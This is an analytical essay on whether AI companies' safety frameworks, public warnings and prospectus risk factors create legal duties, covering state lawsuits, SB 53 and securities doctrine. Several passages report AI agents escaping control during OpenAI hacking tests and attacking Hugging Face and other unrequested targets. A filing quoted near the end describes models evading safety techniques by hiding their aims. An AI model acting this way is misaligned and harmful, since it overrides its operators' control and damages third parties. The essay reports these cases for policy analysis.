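State attorneys general can act on dangerous conduct as well as on false claims. On 3 August 2026, the attorneys general of Iowa and 14 other states told OpenAI in a letter that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws through the Hugging Face hack (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They asked it to preserve eleven categories of records, including its policies for safe testing and any internal complaints about safeguards. They also told it to stop the type of hacking test that led to the incident until it could show it had those tests under control.

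The letter does not cite OpenAI's framework or accuse the company of breaking a promise. The attorneys general would have had much the same complaint if OpenAI had never published a safety policy, so any change the letter produced would be weak evidence that such policies constrain companies.

California's case relies more on OpenAI's own words. The state opened a formal investigation of the hack in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state sued on 16 November.

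The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. According to the state, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

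The complaint's first page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers misleading statements as well as business practices that break other laws. The nuisance claim does not require a promise, because it concerns the danger to the public.

California wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices in question (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The total would depend on how the court counted violations. Counting one for each of 80 incidents would bring it to $200,000 per defendant, while counting one for each of a million misled users would bring it to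 $2.5 billion.

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to its published reports and the safeguards it had strengthened since the hack. The state has not yet proved its allegations in court. Attorney General Rob Bonta repeated them in a newsletter a week after suing, according to The Jerusalem Post's *California sues OpenAI over alleged AI safety failures*, but there was still no ruling.

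Private groups are trying to use the same law to sue more of the industry. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which the consumer group Public Citizen and two other organisations joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies as defendants. The law has an extra requirement for private plaintiffs, who must show that they lost money or property.

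Other states have sued over ChatGPT's effects on its users. The Florida Attorney General accused OpenAI in June of "falsely assuring users it was safe", and at least eight states had brought similar suits by November. These cases are about ordinary product claims, which customers are more likely to have read than a safety framework.

### A promise made to the state

A company can also turn a promise into an agreement with the authorities. In October 2025, to complete its restructuring, OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California, whose attorney general supervises charities, including OpenAI's non-profit parent. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025) announced concessions to ensure that the charity's assets served their purpose and that "safety will be prioritized".

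Under the agreed terms, directors of OpenAI's business may consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. The non-profit's safety committee can also halt the release of a model.

OpenAI cannot change this agreement just by publishing a new version, as it can with the Preparedness Framework. But the duty to put the mission first would be hard to enforce. Directors who approved a risky launch could say that the mission required OpenAI to stay ahead of less careful rivals, and a court might be reluctant to disagree.

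### When investors can sue

Shareholders can sue a company that misleads them about safety, but they must prove that the false statement was important to investors and that the company made it knowingly or recklessly. Two cases from other industries show which statements courts take seriously.

In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), shareholders sued a health insurer whose share price had fallen after the government barred it from enrolling new Medicare patients. Cigna had told investors that it had "established policies and procedures to comply with applicable requirements", and its code of ethics stressed integrity. A federal appeals court dismissed the case because it considered these statements too generic for a reasonable investor to rely on. It called those in the code of ethics "a textbook example of puffery".

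Shareholders sued Massey Energy after an explosion killed 29 miners at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia in 2010. Massey had repeatedly told investors that it put safety first, and it had published low injury rates to support the claim. The shareholders argued that the rates were false and that the company had a long record of serious violations. In 2012 a federal judge allowed the case to go ahead without deciding whether Massey had committed fraud, and the parties later settled for $265 million.

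An AI company's claim that it is "committed to safety" is closer to the statements in Cigna, while telling investors that monitoring covers all its training runs when it covers only half is closer to those in Massey. Companies therefore face less legal risk from the vaguest statements, which are also the least likely to constrain them.

American law also protects many of a company's predictions and plans if it adds meaningful warnings, but not when the company first sells shares to the public. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore face more risk from specific safety promises in their offering documents for those sales.

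### How the routes compare

Rewriting a promise can change a company's future obligations, but it does not erase liability for what the company has already said or done.

| Route | What the company did wrong | Who can sue | What the company risks | Can rewriting the promise end the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Broke its framework or misled the public about it | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Yes, if it publishes a justification |
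| FTC Act, Section 5 | Misled customers on a point that mattered to them | The FTC | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it | Mostly |
| California's unfair competition and nuisance laws | Misled the public, or acted unfairly, unlawfully or dangerously | The state, and some private plaintiffs | Court orders, repayment and, in state cases, penalties | Only in part, since danger can be unlawful without a promise |
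| Agreement with an attorney general | Broke the agreement | The attorney general | A court order | Not without the state |
| Securities law | Misled investors knowingly or recklessly | Investors | Damages | Mostly |

### One policy for the law and another for the public

OpenAI and Anthropic now each have two safety frameworks. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it considers good practice.

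There are innocent reasons for this. Regulators want companies to cover particular topics in a particular form, while a voluntary policy can include risks that no law covers. A company may also want to try an ambitious safeguard without risking a fine if it fails.

A company with two documents can also choose which promises the law will enforce, by putting modest commitments in the legal document and ambitious ones in the voluntary policy. The public may not notice the difference. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, SB 53 had been in force for less than two months. The law would probably not have stopped the change even if the commitment had been in Anthropic's legal framework, because Anthropic published its reasons immediately.

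The separation may not fully protect either company. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the voluntary policies arguably fit that description. OpenAI made this argument easier by calling the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies wherever a company makes them, so a company that falsely claimed to follow its voluntary policy could still break the law.

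### Stronger promises or weaker ones?

A legal duty to keep a promise gives a company a reason to promise less. SB 53 strengthens that incentive because it sets few minimum standards. A lawyer at an AI company might sensibly advise replacing "we will test every model for six weeks" with "we will test models as appropriate", which is almost impossible to violate. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project complains that companies are writing the "largely inadequate" standards by which others judge them.

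OpenAI's legal framework does not entirely fit this prediction. In it, OpenAI promises to assess loss of control, which its voluntary framework leaves out. OpenAI probably included this promise because the European code requires the assessment. Its commitments became broader as a result, but the missing risk tiers suggest that they did not become more reliable.

The law also gave the Midas Project's complaints more weight. Without SB 53, OpenAI could have answered the February accusation by saying that its framework was voluntary. Instead, it argued that it had complied, and had to explain publicly how it interpreted its own rule. The law's whistleblower protections may also make staff more willing to cite the framework.

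To find out which effect is stronger, a researcher could compare companies' frameworks from before and after January 2026 and count the promises that an outsider could check. Companies just below the $500 million revenue threshold would be a useful comparison because they have no duty to publish and follow a framework. But there are very few of them, and competition has pushed the whole industry towards weaker promises over the same period.

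A regulator could discourage weak promises by setting minimum requirements, as the European code does for the dangers that companies must assess. The regulator could also require companies to announce a change before relying on it. If SB 53 made companies wait 30 days between publishing a weaker rule and releasing a model under it, staff and the public would have time to object while the old promise still applied.

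## Does warning about a danger commit a company to act on it?

A company that wants to avoid trouble over broken promises can warn the public about a danger without promising to act. The heads of the leading AI companies have given such warnings for years, and have said that AI could wipe out humanity.

A warning puts some obligations on the speaker. Someone who calls a bridge unsafe should believe it and have evidence. If that person also runs the bridge and keeps it open, people will ask why. The warning doesn't settle whether to close the bridge, because closing it helps only if drivers would then be safer. If they would all switch to a more dangerous bridge nearby, the operator has an argument for keeping this one open. AI companies similarly argue that the danger is real but that one company stopping alone would not reduce it.

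### One sentence in May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and hundreds of researchers signed it.

The statement did not specify how likely extinction was, how AI might cause it, who should prevent it or how, so people who disagreed about all of these could easily sign it. An open letter two months earlier had called for a specific measure, a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and none of the three had signed it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the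 time.

Signing did not oblige anyone to support a particular law. The first big test came in 2024 with California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and allowed the state to sue them over serious harm.

| Company | Did its head sign in May 2023? | Position on the 2024 bill |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Opposed it and preferred federal rules |
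| Google DeepMind | Yes | Its parent, Google, opposed it |
| Anthropic | Yes | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| Meta | No | Opposed it |
| xAI | No | Elon Musk supported it |

The governor vetoed the bill. Among these five companies, signing the statement did not predict support for the bill, though five is too few for statistics. OpenAI's position on regulation also changed. Two weeks before the statement, Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Anthropic was more consistent. In 2025 it opposed a proposed federal ban on state AI laws and, unlike OpenAI, endorsed Senate Bill 53 before it passed.

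The optimists think the statement raised the standard by which people judge the signatories, and there is some evidence for this. When OpenAI opposed the 2024 bill, two former employees publicly complained that Altman had often called for regulation and was now against it. This is the first step of moral entrapment, in which a public position makes related criticism hard to dismiss. But the criticism had no visible effect on OpenAI, which did not change its position on the bill.

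Others read the statement as publicity, since a product that might end the world sounds powerful and a distant catastrophe can distract from present harms. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, said in October 2023 that some large companies were stirring up fear of extinction to avoid competing with free, open models. His explanation fits Altman's request for licences, which small rivals would struggle to get, but not OpenAI's later opposition to strict rules. It also doesn't explain why many academics with nothing to sell signed the statement. The signatories may have meant what they said and still disliked every bill that would have burdened them.

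### Two calls to slow down

The warnings of 2026 were more specific. In June, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block dangerous AI (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

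On 12 September Amodei went further and wrote that the industry must improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and that the agents that hacked Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

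Amodei's plan had three steps, and only the first was a commitment by Anthropic. The company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. The second step, common standards and limits on the rate of progress, needed the cooperation of the other companies in democratic countries. The third needed agreement with authoritarian governments. He added that pacing "does not mean halting" training.

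Altman supported pacing AI development and said the shift towards safety would have a cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). He had already hinted at a pact between companies in an interview reported in Oreskovic's *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (2026). On 23 September he asked the United Nations Security Council for international standards that would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance. Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026) reports that he called any catastrophic risk unacceptable, whether estimated at 10 percent or 0.1 percent. He also said companies should not train a model without a strong case that it will stay under human control.

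Altman and Amodei both told the Council that their companies would slow down if they had to. Altman said, "We have unilaterally slowed down in the past", and that OpenAI would do so again. Amodei said, "We will slow down as much as necessary". Neither of these apparent pause commitments includes a condition that an outsider could check, so each company decides when slowing down is necessary.

ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) pointed out that by then both companies had released new models in the week or so since their first calls. The releases are weak evidence of insincerity, even though they look bad, because a company finishes most of the work on a model long before its release and Amodei had not proposed to stop releasing models.

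OpenAI's next steps fit Altman's words better. Within days it widened a pause in training and held back a model it had planned to launch. But the pause began because a safeguard had failed, so OpenAI might have paused even if Altman had never spoken in New York. His speech did give critics a standard to quote, which would make it awkward for OpenAI to train a model without making the strong case he had demanded.

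Anthropic kept the one specific promise it had made, at least at first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei reported that evaluators had started work. He also proposed a law that would pace development and set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over the work of improving AI. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise them.

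According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's October filing for its first sale of shares made clear that, beyond the evaluators, the company would pace its work only if the whole industry did. He also took the filing to mean that Anthropic would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Six weeks before the filing, Amodei had written that the industry should pursue this "very carefully, if at all". A company can consistently ask for a law against work it would otherwise feel forced to do, but its warning does not limit that work until such a law exists.

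### Would stopping alone help?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a fear among American companies and officials that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China. This argument is partly right. If a company three months ahead of its nearest rival stops, it can delay a dangerous ability by at most three months, because the rival will then reach it. Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety research, which no company could provide alone unless it had that long a lead.

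But this reasoning applies only to dangers that any advanced model would create. If a company's own agents are breaking into other people's computers, the company can reduce that danger immediately by stopping the training run, whatever its rivals do.

The argument is also in tension with Amodei's theory of a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices lead others to adopt them. Amodei says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies almost always became more interested in it. If one company can influence its rivals so strongly, slowing down alone might influence them too. Perhaps only practices that require little sacrifice spread this way. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence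 faster by staying in the lead. He considers this a bad trade if the safety practices that spread are inadequate.

Competition law makes a joint pause harder, since an agreement between rivals to stop work might be illegal. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, explains that a company that pauses on its own raises little such concern, because there is no agreement. The companies are therefore asking for a slowdown that needs government help while declining to pause on their own, which they could do immediately. They have a reason for this if they are right about their rivals, but it also means that they give up little by making the call. The day before Altman's speech, President Trump had told the United Nations that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI.

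Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A joint slowdown could preserve a leader's advantage, and Amodei presents it as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This gives Anthropic a commercial motive for asking, though a leader that truly feared its own technology would make the same request.

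### What happens when a company reports that the risk is high?

Anthropic warns the public more regularly. It promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months under the Responsible Scaling Policy it rewrote in February 2026. The report covers all the models it has released, and any models used only internally that it decides could add significant risk. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic must set out the overall risk, the marginal risk and its reasons for going ahead.

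Marginal risk is the danger that Anthropic's models add to what would exist without them. Suppose all AI models together create a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe, and the chance would be 4.9 percent without Anthropic's (these figures are invented). The marginal risk is then 0.1 percentage points. Anthropic could call the overall risk unacceptable and still release its next model because the marginal risk is small. If five companies had similar models, each could make the same calculation and none would stop.

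When Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Staff with ordinary security clearance can read the full text. The policy requires an outside reviewer only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed a significant amount from the public version. The reviewer then judges, among other things, whether the missing passages change the conclusions. In other cases, Anthropic largely assesses itself unless the Trust asks for a review. Amodei conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) calls this a real admission. The embedded evaluators are supposed to help, since they can look for what the company left out.

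Williams and Freund worry that nobody will react strongly if Anthropic reports an unacceptable risk and carries on. A pause would harm the company so much that governments would have to take its fear seriously, whereas a report does it little harm. Readers may reasonably conclude that the danger can't be so bad if the people who describe it keep working. Anthropic also has less reason to hide a serious risk than it had under the old policy, so under the new policy its warnings may be more honest but heeded by fewer people.

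### Warnings that protect the company

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the public. The section on risks is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). It takes up 93 of the 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

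Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, and that it may become worse at measuring whether they behave as intended. A catastrophe could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover, according to the passages quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

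American law requires companies to tell investors about important risks, and Anthropic's warnings are mostly about risks to its business. For example, it says that failing to keep safety measures up to date could lead to incidents, regulation and damage to its reputation. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays the danger down, and notes that it mentions the threat to humanity only briefly.

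Warning about a danger can help a company defend itself against shareholder lawsuits. Suppose a company tells investors that it expects its safeguards to work, but they fail and the share price falls. Shareholders may sue, claiming that the forecast misled them. If the company had clearly warned them that the safeguards could fail, it can argue that they knew the risk when they bought their shares.

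The protection is weaker in initial public offerings because the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which shields many forecasts at other times, does not apply to them. Buyers in these offerings can also sue over a false or misleading prospectus without proving that the company knew it was false. The company can still rely on the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, an older rule made by judges, under which specific warnings can make an optimistic forecast too unimportant to have misled anyone. In 1993 a federal appeals court used this doctrine to reject a suit by bondholders in Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. The prospectus had predicted that the casino would earn enough to pay them but had also described in detail why it might not.

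The doctrine covers forecasts, so it does not excuse a false statement about the present. A company can even face a lawsuit for warning that something "could" happen when it already has. In 2021 another appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent, Alphabet, which had referred investors to its earlier warnings about privacy without telling them about a flaw it had since found. A risk factor therefore obliges a company to keep investors truthfully informed, but not to make the product safer.

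A warning in a prospectus also doesn't protect a company from lawsuits by people who never bought its shares. If one of Anthropic's models damaged a hospital's systems, the hospital could quote the prospectus to show that Anthropic had foreseen such harm, and argue that the company had not taken reasonable care to prevent it. Amodei wants such claims to remain possible. In a passage of his November essay quoted by Mowshowitz, he writes that new AI laws should not weaken companies' existing liability for harm they cause through carelessness.
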